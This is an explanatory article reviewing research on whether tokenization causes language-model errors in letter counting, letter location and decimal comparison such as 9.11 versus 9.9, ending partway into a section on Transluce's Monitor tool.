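# Do larger models and reasoning training remove errors caused by tokenizers?

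## How tokenizers hide letters and digits from a model

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, from one character to a whole word, that the model receives as a single unit. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the model receives it, using a fixed procedure and a fixed vocabulary. The documentation for *tiktoken*, OpenAI's tokenizer software, gives the average token length as about four bytes, or about four letters in English.

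Many people blame tokenization for errors that look absurd in otherwise capable models, such as counting two r's in "strawberry" instead of three or ranking 9.11 above 9.9. In *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) also blame it for models' trouble with spelling, reversing strings, simple arithmetic and languages other than English. From 2024 on, several of these errors became rarer in larger models and in models trained to work through a problem before answering. Whether the tokenizer caused each error depends on what it does to a word or a number.

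### Byte-pair encoding

Nearly all language models use subword tokenizers, which keep common words whole and break rare ones into pieces. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, began in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words, because translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not translate or produce any word outside them.

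The method starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbours, replaces the most frequent pair with a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size that the developer chose beforehand. Karpathy and Turgutlu run it on the string aaabdaaabac:

- Start: a a a b d a a a b a c (11 symbols)
- Replace aa with Z: Z a b d Z a b a c (9 symbols)
- Replace ab with Y: Z Y d Z Y a c (7 symbols)
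- Replace ZY with X: X d X a c (5 symbols)

The string contains seven a's. In the last line, only one is still a separate symbol, and each of the two X's contains three of the others. The symbol X doesn't show this, so counting the a's from the last line requires already knowing what X stands for.

Once the tokenizer has its list of merges, it applies them in the same order to any new text. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example in which merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" split the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". That split happens to follow English grammar, but the merges depend only on frequency. According to the glossary page *Tokens & Embeddings / Tokenization*, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "belie" and "vable".

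Each token in the finished vocabulary has an ID number, and the model receives only these numbers. GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, receives "Hello world" as 15496 and 995. The model uses each ID to look up one row of an embedding table, a grid of numbers adjusted during training, and that row enters the network. The ID is a label that doesn't encode the token's spelling. Software can turn the IDs back into the exact original text because it has a list that pairs each ID with its characters. The model doesn't have this list, so whatever it has learned about the letters inside token 15496 came from its training text.

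Developers accept this because the alternatives are less efficient. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that using single letters as tokens would require too many predictions per text, while using whole words would require too many distinct tokens. According to Brendan Long's essay *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* (2025), a model that worked on characters would fit only a quarter as much text into the same context as a model with four characters per token. Long knew of promising designs that work without a fixed tokenizer, but of no leading model that used such a design.

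### How "strawberry" reaches the model

Popular explanations of the famous miscount usually show the word as str-aw-berry. GPT-4's tokenizer does split the bare word this way, and the blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) gives the three token IDs as 496, 675 and 15717. In a sentence, though, a space normally comes before the word, and tokenizers of this kind attach the space to the word that follows. Long ran the whole question "How many R's are in strawberry?" through the tokenizer of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, and got eight tokens. One of them, ID 101830, covers the entire word and its leading space.

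| Text | Tokenizer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "strawberry" with no space before it | GPT-4 | str, aw, berry |
| "strawberry" with no space before it | GPT-4o | three tokens |
| "strawberry" after a space | GPT-4o | one token |
| "STRAWBERRY" after a space | GPT-4o | four tokens |

The two GPT-4o rows with three and four tokens come from a reader's comment under *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives another split, st-raw-berry, without naming the tokenizer. Models therefore don't all receive this word in the same way, and even one model receives it in several ways. *Say Anything but This* (2026) notes that the versions with and without a space have separate IDs and separate representations. A model may therefore have learned the spelling of one version better than the other.

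Tokenizers differ between developers and change over time. The string "riedenheit" is one token for ChatGPT and three for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the discussion under Long's essay. OpenAI moved from the cl100k_base encoding for GPT-4 to o200k_base for GPT-4o, according to its guide *How to count tokens with Tiktoken*. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 a new tokenizer and said that the same input could take up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Simon Willison (2026) measured 1.46 times as many on one long prompt. He also reports an outside experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models returned identical token counts on all 31 test texts, which suggests that they share a tokenizer, though OpenAI had not confirmed this.

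### How numbers reach the model

Before any merging, most tokenizers use a rule to split text into chunks, and no merge can cross a chunk boundary. This rule determines how numbers are split. The early GPT tokenizers had no special rule for digits, so they split numbers inconsistently. For example, GPT-2 receives 127 as one token but 677 as two. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found the same inconsistency in GPT-3, where 710 may have its own token while 711 does not.

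Later developers imposed order, in two different ways. The number 8302080, an example from Singh and Strouse, shows the difference:

| Rule | 8302080 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of three from the left | 830, 208, 0 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 |
| Single digits | 8, 3, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma 3 |

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) inferred how private tokenizers split numbers from the token counts that companies report to customers. For Gemini 2.5, the count rises by one for each digit, so the model almost certainly receives each digit as a separate token. For Claude Opus 4.1, the count is one token for every three digits, plus one for any one or two digits left over. This fits the GPT pattern, although the count alone is not enough to tell whether the grouping starts from the left or the right.

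Whether a tokenizer groups digits from the left or the right affects addition. The sum of 8302080 and 3529456 is 11831536. Grouped from the left, the two numbers begin with the tokens 830 and 352, and the answer begins with 118. Because the answer is one digit longer, 118 counts hundred-thousands while 830 and 352 count ten-thousands, so the model cannot add the first tokens to get the first token of the answer. If a user types commas, as in 8,302,080, the groups start from the right and all three numbers line up at the thousands. If each digit is its own token, the places still shift by one, but the model receives every digit separately.

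Newer tokenizers do not all group digits from the right, although Long's essay treats this problem as solved on the assumption that they do. Bie and colleagues describe GPT-5's tokenizer as taking groups of three from the left and leaving any remaining one or two digits at the end. Researchers have not settled on one rule either. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares GPT-4o's rule of one to three digits with a variant that isolates each digit and another that leaves digits to the merging procedure.

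### Character-level tasks and chains of thought

A character-level task is one whose answer depends on single characters, such as counting the r's in a word, naming its fourth letter, replacing every e, or writing it backwards. A short computer program that receives characters can do these tasks easily, but a language model has to get the spelling from somewhere other than its input. Long concludes that the model can only rely on what it memorized in training. One commenter replied that a person who hears the word "strawberry" sees no letters either, and can still spell it and count them. The two positions are close, since Long agrees that models memorize spellings. Neither Long nor the commenter settles how reliably a model recalls a spelling when the question does not ask for one.

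A model can be prompted to recall the spelling in a chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before its final answer. An answer without such text is a direct answer. If the model first writes the word letter by letter, the letters become separate tokens in the text from which it continues. Users in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, found this early and told ChatGPT to split the word into letters before counting. A model can still miscount after spelling the word out. In an example from *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, an ordinary model correctly wrote S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, wrote that it saw one R, and then gave the total as two.

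A reasoning model is trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that lead to good results), to write a long chain of thought before every answer without being prompted to. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) includes one such chain on the strawberry question. The model correctly locates the r's at positions 3, 8 and 9, but then writes, "Wait, but I always thought strawberry has two Rs." It re-spells the word several times before giving the final answer of three.

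### The strawberry question in 2024

The question became a popular test of chatbots in the summer of 2024. The blog post with the GPT-4 split, dated 10 August, suggests having the model write and run a line of Python code. By 28 August the linguistics blog Language Log had discussed the question in *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024). A reader there reported that GPT-3.5 first answered "one" and then accepted any number up to seven, as long as he raised it by one each time.

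In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and presented it as a system that thinks before it answers. Its code name had been Strawberry, which many people took as a reference to the joke. According to Willison, Noam Brown of OpenAI denied this, saying that the company had picked a random word and that the match was "a complete coincidence" as far as it knew.

The December 2024 Language Log post *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* found that GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chatbot, now counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly. When asked to count the e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence, it went word by word, miscounted the e's in 10 of 71 words, left some words out, and gave a total of 56. The correct total is 50, and its own counts for each word add up to 55. Tokenization may explain the miscounted words, but it hardly explains the addition error, which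 involved no letters.

A reader of the post found that the chatbot's answer depended on the question's wording. It correctly answered 'How many instances of the letter R are there in the word "strawberry"?' but still said "two" to "How many Rs are in strawberry?" Tokenization may explain the difference. GPT-4o has a single token for a space followed by "strawberry", which covers the word in the second question. In the first, a quotation mark comes before the word, so the tokenizer splits it into pieces. But the questions also differ in other ways, and one reader's trial can't show which difference mattered. The second answer does cast doubt on a common account of the error, in which the model counts the two r's in the token "berry" and misses the one in "str". If the reader was also using GPT-4o, the model used in the post, the second question contained neither token.

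Another reader suspected that OpenAI had hard-coded the famous answer. Mark Liberman, a linguist who writes for the blog, replied that GPT-4o now seemed to count any letter in any single word correctly. The same day, a third reader got an answer of two for the number of r's in "cranberry", which has three. People outside OpenAI could not tell whether the company had patched one answer or improved the model's letter counting in general.

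By March 2026, the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) said that models failed the strawberry question "until recently". A correct answer to the best-known example does not show that errors caused by tokenization have gone. These are errors that would be absent or rarer if the same model read the same text character by character. Even a large drop in them would not show whether models with different tokenizers still err on different questions. The remaining errors could fall on different words for GPT than for Gemini, because the two receive those words in different pieces. If the errors fall on the same hard words for both, a user who asks one model to check the other gains little from the difference between their tokenizers.

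## How to tell whether the tokenizer caused an error

A model that counts two r's in "strawberry" may have recalled the wrong spelling, or recalled the right one and miscounted. The answer is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers need to know how the same model would do if it received the letters one by one.

### Tokenization-caused and tokenizer-specific errors

An error is caused by the tokenizer if the same model would make it less often when reading single characters. Identifying such errors requires error rates over many questions, because a model also makes occasional errors when the tokenizer doesn't obscure any of the text.

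A tokenization-caused error is tokenizer-specific if its place or form depends on which tokenizer the model uses. For example, grouping digits in threes from the left misaligns two numbers with their sum when the sum is one digit longer. Any errors that result should occur mostly in sums that gain a digit, and they should not occur with a tokenizer that groups from the right. By contrast, a model that has never learned the spelling of its tokens would count letters badly with any subword vocabulary, and a different vocabulary might not change which words it gets wrong.

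A counting error would remain even if the model received every letter separately. GPT-4o made a similar error when adding up its own counts for the Declaration of Independence.

The "same model" requirement in the definition is hard to meet. A model trained on ordinary tokens has had little training on text split into single letters, so giving it single letters exposes the spelling but also makes the input unfamiliar. A model trained on letters from the start wouldn't have this problem, but it is a different model. Most studies avoid the issue by leaving the input alone and comparing words that the tokenizer happens to split differently.

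### Correlations across words

The largest study of this kind is by Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*. They sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a collection of web and other text, with equal coverage of each length, and built four tasks from them:

- Count a letter: how many times does "s" appear in "mississippi"? (4)
- Count distinct letters: how many unique characters are in "balloon"? (5)
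- Find the first occurrence: at what position is the first "e" in "cheese", starting from 0? (2)
- Find the last occurrence: at what position is the last "n" in "cinnamon", starting from 0? (7)

Seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, answered directly because the prompt told them to give only the final number. Uzan and Pinter scored each answer as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, then calculated how strongly correctness correlated with properties of the string. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative correlation means accuracy falls as the property increases. The table shows averages over the seven models.

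| Task | Accuracy | String length | True answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 77.3% | -0.209 | -0.307 | -0.048 | n/a |
| Count distinct letters | 48.0% | -0.383 | -0.233 | -0.143 | n/a |
| Find first occurrence | 43.6% | -0.185 | -0.306 | 0.000 | -0.230 |
| Find last occurrence | 32.4% | -0.185 | 0.071 | -0.039 | -0.148 |

Counting how often a letter appears in a word, such as the r's in "strawberry", was the easiest of the four tasks. In that task, the true count accounts for about 9% of the variation in correctness, and the number of tokens accounts for less than 1%. Uzan and Pinter conclude that tokenization matters little for counting letters and more for locating them.

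The near-zero figure for the number of tokens is weaker evidence than it looks. A string with more tokens tends to be longer, which makes counting harder. But among strings of equal length, those with more tokens have shorter tokens, which may make their letters easier to recall. These two effects could cancel out. The number of tokens also varies little, because at about four letters per token, most strings of 4 to 10 characters would have only one to three tokens.

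The larger problem is that nearly all the strings reached the models in multi-letter tokens, which hide the individual letters, so the comparison has no group of strings with visible letters. If hiding the letters made every string harder by a similar amount, the number of tokens would not correlate with errors, even if the effect were large. The comparison can only detect differences between ways of hiding letters.

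The evidence on locating letters is stronger, because accuracy fell with the length of the token that contained the letter. Long tokens occur only in long strings, but string length doesn't explain the drop, because it correlates with accuracy less strongly than token length does. For GPT-4o, the best model in the study, the correlations for the first occurrence of a letter are -0.245 with token length and -0.136 with string length. For the last occurrence, they are -0.259 and -0.180. The letter's position doesn't explain the drop either, since its correlations are also weaker, at -0.170 for the first occurrence and -0.126 for the last.

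Some weaker models showed almost no effect of token length on the last-occurrence task (-0.010 for GPT-3.5 and -0.019 for Mistral-7B), but they were right only 21% and 16% of the time. Uzan and Pinter found that models tended to overestimate the letter's position on this task, and that GPT-3.5 did much better when the letter was near the end of the string. A habit of guessing high would produce this pattern and could mask any effect of the tokens.

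Uzan and Pinter also measured whether models made errors on the same questions. For each pair of models, they divided the number of questions that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The overlap was negligible for letter counting and substantial for finding the last occurrence, except with GPT-4o. But this ratio rises with the error rate, so the difference doesn't by itself show that counting errors are tokenizer-specific and locating errors are not. If two unrelated models each missed 23% of questions, the average for letter counting, their overlap would be about 13% by chance. At the 68% error rate for the last occurrence, the overlap expected by chance would be about 51%.

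### Random strings of the same length

Another approach is to compare English words with strings that the tokenizer cuts into smaller pieces. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) paired each English word in its vocabulary with a random string of lowercase letters that had the same number of characters. Tokenizers have few long tokens that match random letters, so the random strings averaged 1.9 characters per token, compared with 3.2 for the English words.

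Larni and colleagues tested eight open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download) with 2 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The benchmark has six tasks, including spotting palindromes and finding the longest string in a list. The most relevant task here is to count all the characters in a string. Unlike counting one letter, this doesn't require the model to know which letters the string contains.

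When models answered directly without worked examples, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Accuracy was higher on random strings than on English words at every token count for which both existed. Larni and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer, not the familiarity of the text, explains the difference between English and random input.

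Length alone could produce both results. Words with more tokens are usually longer, and the letters in longer strings are harder to count. Larni and colleagues matched the English and random sets for overall length, but the match doesn't hold among strings with the same number of tokens. At the average number of characters per token, six tokens of English contain about 19 characters, while six tokens of random letters contain about 11. The random strings in each group are therefore probably shorter, and should be easier even if the tokenizer has no effect.

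The drop in accuracy within English also fits poorly with the idea that tokens hide letters. A model receives a one-token word as a single ID that shows none of its letters, yet models almost always gave the word's length correctly. They may have memorized the lengths of common words. The 97.7% figure is based on only 44 items, 43 of them correct.

Larni and colleagues support their explanation with individual errors. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, counted 11 characters in "undeclared" instead of 10. The tokenizer had split the word into "unde", "cl" and "ared". The model also counted 14 characters instead of 13 in both "osphresiology" and "verisimilarly". Larni and colleagues report that nearly all one-character errors occurred in words with multi-character tokens. But most English words have such tokens, including many whose characters models count correctly, so the examples don't show that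 the tokens caused the errors.

The comparison that does control for length is the one between all the English words and all the random strings. The following results are for direct answers from Qwen3.5, an open-weight family from Alibaba, after four worked examples:

| Model | English words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 75.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.5% | 100% |

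The two larger models counted characters more accurately in random strings than in real words of the same length, which is hard to explain without the tokenizer. The smaller tokens in random strings may make the spelling easier to recall, or the tokens may be more uniform in size, so that the number of tokens is a good guide to the number of characters. The smallest model did worse on random strings. Across all models, tasks and prompts, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of those. In many of the other comparisons, models scored close to 100% or close to zero, which left little room for a difference.

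### Splitting the same word into letters

Different strings always differ in more than how they are tokenized. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, instead used the same words and changed how they were split into tokens. They took 500 English words and asked GPT-4o and eight smaller open-weight models four questions about them, including how many times a given letter occurred. They then put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, as in s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, which forces the tokenizer to separate them. In another version, they left the text unchanged and replaced each word's usual tokens with single-letter tokens.

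Xu and Ma kept each word the same and changed only how it was divided into tokens. If the errors occurred because tokens hide letters, accuracy should have risen. They report that it stayed about the same or fell, and they reject the tokenizer explanation. Because only the division into tokens changed, their experiment comes closer to the definition of a tokenization-caused error than any correlation does.

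The letter-counting questions, however, were a poor test of counting. The letter occurred at least once in every word and 1.22 times on average, so at least 78% of the correct answers must have been "one". A program that always answered "one" would therefore have scored at least 78%. On the original words, GPT-4o scored 82.4%, while the eight open-weight models all did worse than that program, scoring between 27.2% and 60.8%. Many of their errors must have been overcounts of a letter that occurred once. Llama 3, for example, found two a's in "confusable". Because most of the answers were "one", the results are weak evidence about whether visible letters help a model count to three.

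Another objection, from Uzan and Pinter, is that added separators make the input longer and unlike the model's training text. The model could handle such text badly enough to cancel any benefit from making the letters visible. Forcing single-letter tokens avoids the extra characters but still divides the text in an unusual way.

Xu and Ma partly answer this objection. They split the words of film reviews and other short texts into characters and asked the models whether the sentiment was positive or negative. Accuracy fell only slightly from the usual 90%-plus, so the models could make sense of text in this form. But recognizing that a spelled-out word means "terrible" is a different skill from counting its letters, and a model can judge a review correctly after misreading many of its words.

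The wording of the question also had a large effect. GPT-4o's accuracy on letter counting ranged from 82.4% to 93.4% across six versions of the question, and Llama 3's from 22.4% to 55.4%. The effect of letter visibility would have to be fairly large and consistent to stand out against differences this large.

Two other results from Xu and Ma suggest that visible letters were not enough, whatever role the tokenizer played. GPT-4o's accuracy approached 100% when it wrote out its reasoning, which usually makes the letters visible but also lets the model count in steps. Separating the letters in the question makes them visible without adding those steps, and it brought no general improvement. Xu and Ma also trained Llama 3 on 10,000 letter-counting examples with worked solutions, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 70.4% with the same tokenizer.

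### Repeated letters within and across tokens

Researchers can test a more specific explanation of the strawberry error without changing the input. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) report in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* that GPT-4o receives the bare word as "st", "raw" and "berry". A model might have learned that "berry" contains an r without learning that it contains two. In that case, a letter that appears twice inside one token should cause more errors than a letter that appears once in each of two tokens. If the model instead counts the r's in "berry" and misses the earlier one, as the popular account holds, the opposite should be true.

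Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. For letters that occurred exactly twice, error rates were similar whether the two copies were in the same token or in different tokens, so neither sharing a token nor being split across tokens explains the errors in general. The models also rarely reported letters that were not in the word. Fu and colleagues conclude that models can recognize the letters and fail mainly at counting them.

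This experiment did not re-split any word, so the two groups contained different words. Two copies of a letter inside one token are often next to each other, as in "berry", while copies in different tokens are usually further apart and in longer words. These differences could hide an effect of the tokens. The letters were inside tokens in both groups, so the result doesn't show how the models would do if the letters were visible to them.

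GPT-4o made at least one error in 17% of the words, and most of the other models did so in more than half. Models made more errors when the count was harder. Errors correlated strongly with the number of repeated letters in a word (0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model) and less with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30). The correlation with tokens is higher than in CharBench, perhaps because Fu and colleagues did not limit their words to 10 characters. Part of it must come from word length, since Xu and Ma found that accuracy began to fall clearly only when words reached 10 characters, the maximum length in CharBench.

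When a letter occurred two or three times, most wrong answers were too low. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned from its training text that "one" is usually a good answer, because most letters that occur in a word occur only once. This explanation involves neither spelling nor tokens. Word frequency made almost no difference, which is surprising if models rely on memorized spellings, since they have had more chances to memorize common words.

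### Counting when nothing is hidden

Hidden letters can't be the only cause of miscounting if models also miscount things they receive whole. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan gave more than 100 versions of language models a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and asked for the number of items. They lengthened the sequence in steps for as long as the average error stayed below 5%.

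Every model eventually failed abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave exact answers up to a certain length, then switched to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far from them. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items, soon answered 60 for every sequence, and later answered 100. Reasoning versions of the same models often used several times as many tokens with little or no improvement.

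Dai and Fan designed the test to exclude tokenization, since the items are identical and the model doesn't need to know any spelling, but the test doesn't quite exclude it. When they changed the symbol or separator, the limit moved for several models, sometimes with almost no change in the number of tokens. The number of tokens can't explain the shifts in those cases, but the choice of tokens may, because a different symbol gives the model different tokens. The test shows that models have a counting limit even when every item is visible, but not that the limit is the same however the items are written.

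A limit of 26 repeated symbols does not explain why a model would fail to count three r's. Lists of different words are closer to that task because neighbouring items differ, as most neighbouring letters in a word do. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven models bracketed lists of 3 to 15 items to count. Some lists contained common English words, and others contained random strings, which took about four times as many tokens per item.

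| Model | Lists of common words | Lists of random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% |

All seven models miscounted short lists of familiar words, and all seven did better on lists of random strings, which the tokenizer broke into more pieces. Splitting items into more tokens therefore did not make counting harder. Ait Hou and colleagues note that the random strings were also more distinctive, which may have made them easier to tell apart. They limit their conclusion to lists and do not extend it to counting letters inside words.

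The wrong answers followed patterns that are hard to connect with the input. Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of 10 common words correctly but only 5% of the lists of 11, which it usually counted as 12. Gemma 2 27B also tended to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B gave the same mid-sized number for longer lists. Because even models from the same family can fail on different questions, a difference between two models' errors is not enough to show that the tokenizer caused them.

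Ait Hou and colleagues also found that the networks usually contained the correct count even when they answered wrongly. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a network's internal numbers, recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of these cases. When three of the models had to list the items before giving the number, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%. The items had already been visible to the models, so the improvement must have come from how they produced their answers.

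If a model counts letters correctly only after writing s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, its original error may have come from tokenization, from poor counting, or from both. The improvement is usually attributed to the model being able to read the letters once they are spelled out, but writing out the items also corrects errors in lists whose items were already visible to the model.

### Removing the tokenizer

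The most direct test would use a model that reads characters or bytes. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and each ordinary English letter takes up one. Larni and colleagues cite two such models, ByT5 and CANINE, as more robust on character-level tasks. But these models also differ from ordinary chatbots in design and training, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of seeing individual letters.

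Converting a trained model to read bytes would come closer to the definition. Developers would replace its tokenizer with byte input and continue training until the model could read the new format. The converted model would keep much of what the original had learned. Developers would also have to give the original model, with its tokenizer in place, the same amount of further training on the same text, because an improvement might otherwise come from the extra training. Training several models that differ only in their subword tokenizers is a narrower test. It can reveal errors specific to particular tokenizers, but not errors that every subword tokenizer causes, because those would appear in all the models.

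### Counting letters and locating letters

The evidence that the tokenizer is the main cause of counting errors is weak. Xu and Ma ran the only experiment here that made the letters of the same word visible, and they found no general improvement. Models also miscount lists in which every item is visible to them. But the experiment mostly used words in which the answer was "one", and it tested models from 2024 that had little practice with separated letters, so it could have missed a moderate effect on words with several copies of a letter. Models also judge the length of random strings more accurately than that of English words of the same length, which suggests that tokenization contributes to errors about word length, at least in some models.

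The evidence suggests that the tokenizer causes errors in locating letters, but it is only correlational. GPT-4o did worse when the letter was inside a longer token, and neither the string's length nor the letter's position alone explains this. A model can count the r's in a word from the number of r's in each token, but to give a letter's position it also needs the order of the letters inside the token and the exact length of every token before it. Longer tokens could plausibly make this harder. None of Xu and Ma's four questions asked for a position, so their negative result doesn't apply to locating letters.

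Researchers could test both tasks fairly cleanly with ordinary tokenizers. A quotation mark before a word can change how GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it, as happens with "strawberry". Researchers could ask the same question about thousands of words with and without quotation marks, then compare the words whose split changes with those whose split stays the same. The second group would show the effect of the quotation marks alone. Both versions would be familiar to the model, unlike words with their letters separated.

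## Why models said 9.11 is larger than 9.9

With the decimal error, a researcher can reverse the quotation-mark test by keeping the two numbers and their tokens the same and changing only the text around them.

Models in 2024 often said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9, although 9.9 equals 9.90 and is 0.79 larger. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the surprising mistakes of models that could solve much harder mathematical problems. Several studies use 9.8 instead of 9.9, which creates the same difficulty. In both pairs, the larger number has fewer digits after the point, so anyone who reads those digits as whole numbers picks 9.11, because 11 is larger than 8 or 9.

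### Three explanations

In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, Ni attributes the error to the tokenizer, which splits 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and 9.9 into 9, a point and 9. On this account, the model compares the last tokens and judges 9.11 larger because 11 is larger than 9. Ni offers no experiment that changes the tokens, but the explanation is easy to test with a model that receives each digit as its own token. The first digits after the point would then be 1 and 9, and comparing them would give the right answer.

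Another explanation is that the model doesn't treat the strings as decimals. Software version 9.11 comes after version 9.9, verse 11 of a Bible chapter comes after verse 9, and Americans write the date of the September 11 attacks as 9/11. All of these occur in training text. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) gives this idea some general support. It describes how models can treat digits such as 911 as a number or as a string of characters, depending on context. Its tests on six models include a realistic decision in which treating digits as a string led to wrong answers.

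The layout of the prompt may matter too. A question can stand alone, follow the letter Q, or sit between the markers that chat software adds around a user's message. The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| Cause of the error | Models with single-digit tokens | Similar pairs, such as 3.4 and 3.25 | Same question in another layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Few errors | Same error | Same error |
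| Context | Errors as common as elsewhere | Error mainly where the numbers resemble dates, verses or versions | Error may change |
| Prompt format | No clear expectation | No clear expectation | Error appears or disappears |

### Models that receive each digit separately

According to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), Qwen 2.5 gives each digit its own token, as Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma do, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Pythia have tokens for multi-digit numbers. *MoMaTune* (2026) adds the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 to the single-digit group.

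At least one of these models made the error anyway. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes an answer in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares 9.11 with 9.8 in a chain of thought. The model correctly writes that the whole-number parts are equal and that the decimal parts are .11 and .8. It then concludes that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. The tokenizer had not joined the two 1s, so the model must have combined them into "eleven" itself. We can't tell from one answer how often this happens, but it shows that the error doesn't require a token for 11.

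Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, gives error rates for 9.8 against 9.11 in six models, before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions:

| Model | Digits | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Grouped | 90% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Grouped | 95% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Grouped | 60% | 70% |
| Gemma-1B | Single | 85% | 10% |
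| Gemma-2B | Single | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Single | 20% | 25% |

In the right-hand column, every model with grouped digits did worse than every model with single digits, as one would expect if the tokenizer were to blame. But both Gemma models erred at least 80% of the time before instruction training, and their error rates then fell sharply even though they kept the same single-digit tokens. The tokenizer can't explain that drop.

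These rates are also hard to trust. Sandoval reports running each model 10 times, but 10 runs cannot produce an error rate of 85% or 5%. The runs used temperature 0, at which a model always takes the most probable next token, so all 10 should have given the same answer.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested a different comparison more carefully. They asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. They also trained a linear probe to read the correct ranking from each model's internal activations.

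| Model | Digits | Correct answers | Correct ranking from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Single | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Single | 50.0% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Single | 70.0% | 98.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Single | 64.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Grouped | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Grouped | 57.8% | 95.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Grouped | 53.4% | 93.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The probe did slightly better on all four models that tokenize each digit separately than on any of the other three, so separate digits may help a model represent the size of a number. This is weak evidence at most, because there are only seven models and they differ in many other ways. But in the models' actual answers, both the best and the worst results came from models with separate digits. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, whatever the values were.

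Tokenization did not prevent any of these models from representing which number was larger. They mainly had difficulty producing the answer. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6% with the tokenizers unchanged. Yuchi and colleagues caution that a probe shows what information a network contains but not whether the network uses it, and they did not probe the models on pairs such as 9.11 and 9.9.

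Giving each digit its own token doesn't guarantee that a model represents place value well either. *MoMaTune* measures how far a model's internal representation moves when one digit of a number such as 0.4271 changes. A change to the first digit after the point changes the number's value a thousand times as much as the same change to the fourth. In four models with single-digit tokens, the representation moved only 1.1 to 2.1 times as far.

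*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports the same general pattern in how two models with different tokenizers compared quantities with units. Qwen3 receives most digits as separate tokens, while Olmo 3 mainly receives them in groups of three. The study couldn't have detected the 9.11 error, however, because every number in it had exactly three decimals. In that form, 9.11 and 9.9 become 9.110 and 9.900, and comparing 110 with 900 as whole numbers gives the right answer.

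### Dates, Bible verses and version numbers

Evidence for the context explanation comes from Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for inspecting AI models. In October 2024 it released Monitor, which displays the activity of individual neurons inside Llama-3.1-8B. Neurons are the network's internal units, and their values change with the text. Monitor also automatically checks for groups of active neurons that seem unrelated to the question.

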